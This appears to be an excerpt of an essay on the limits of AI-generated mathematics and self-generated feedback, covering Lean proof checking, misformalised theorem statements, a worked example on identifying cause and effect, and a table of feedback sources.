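On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

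About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean code might have problems.

This is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the error was more likely than not to turn up in a manuscript without code even if code made no difference to reliability. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean rejects a proof with a sign error unless Lean itself has a bug. Its developers had to fix a bug of this kind in 2026.

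Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives the example of a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the attempt as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and the mistake can go unnoticed.

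Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. For a manuscript on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proved only one of the corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and Xena had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But someone who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement with the original, so this step needs human judgement even though checking the proof does not.

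### Finding out which causes which

Some questions remain open however much computation a learner does, because the answer isn't in the data. Suppose the visitor inspects 100 houses and notes which have ivy and which have damp walls.

| | Damp | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 40 | 10 |
| No ivy | 10 | 40 |

Perhaps ivy makes walls damp. Half the houses have ivy, and walls become damp in 80% of houses with ivy and 20% of those without. Or perhaps ivy prefers damp walls. Half the houses are damp, and ivy takes hold on 80% of the damp ones and 20% of the dry ones. Both accounts predict exactly the same table, because any joint probability can be split in either order:

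$$P(\text{ivy})\,P(\text{damp}\mid\text{ivy}) = P(\text{damp})\,P(\text{ivy}\mid\text{damp})$$

The direction of the cause is therefore not identifiable from these observations.

She can find out by intervening. She strips the ivy from half the houses, chosen at random, and waits for the walls to dry. If ivy causes damp, about 20% of the stripped houses will be damp, compared with 50% of the others. If damp attracts ivy, or if shade causes both, the figure will be 50% for both groups. To tell these two explanations apart, she could treat the walls of some houses against damp and see whether the ivy dies back.

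Observation is sometimes enough if the learner makes further assumptions. For measured quantities, the shape of the random variation can reveal which one causes the other, much as it lets a program separate two voices. A language model can also learn from reports of other people's experiments in its training text, such as whether ivy causes damp. But it can't settle a question that nobody has tested until someone does the experiment.

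### What counts as a system's own data

A check outside the model adds new facts only if its result depends on something that the learner's data and rules don't already determine. A Python interpreter is a separate program, but a model that knew the rules of Python perfectly could work out the same outputs without it, only more slowly, so the interpreter would give that model no new facts.

| Source of feedback | What enters from outside | Own data alone? |
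|---|---|---|
| Votes and self-verification | Only random numbers | Yes |
| Logical induction | Proofs that follow from the axioms | Yes, if the axioms count as data |
| Self-play | Results that follow from the rules | Yes, if the learner has the rules |
| Running programs, checking proofs | Results that follow from the rules | Yes in principle, but the tool also corrects mistakes about the rules |
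| Tests and formal statements written by people | Human judgement about what is wanted | No |
| Experiments | New observations | No |

The fourth row is the hardest to classify. Real models learn the rules of Python and Lean imperfectly, so a tool's output may correct a belief that the model would never have corrected alone. The tool then provides very reliable feedback on a narrow subject, as a teacher would. A program can also read a thermometer or download a page. Its output may depend on facts that were not in the model's data, in which case the data-processing inequality no longer limits what the model can learn from it.
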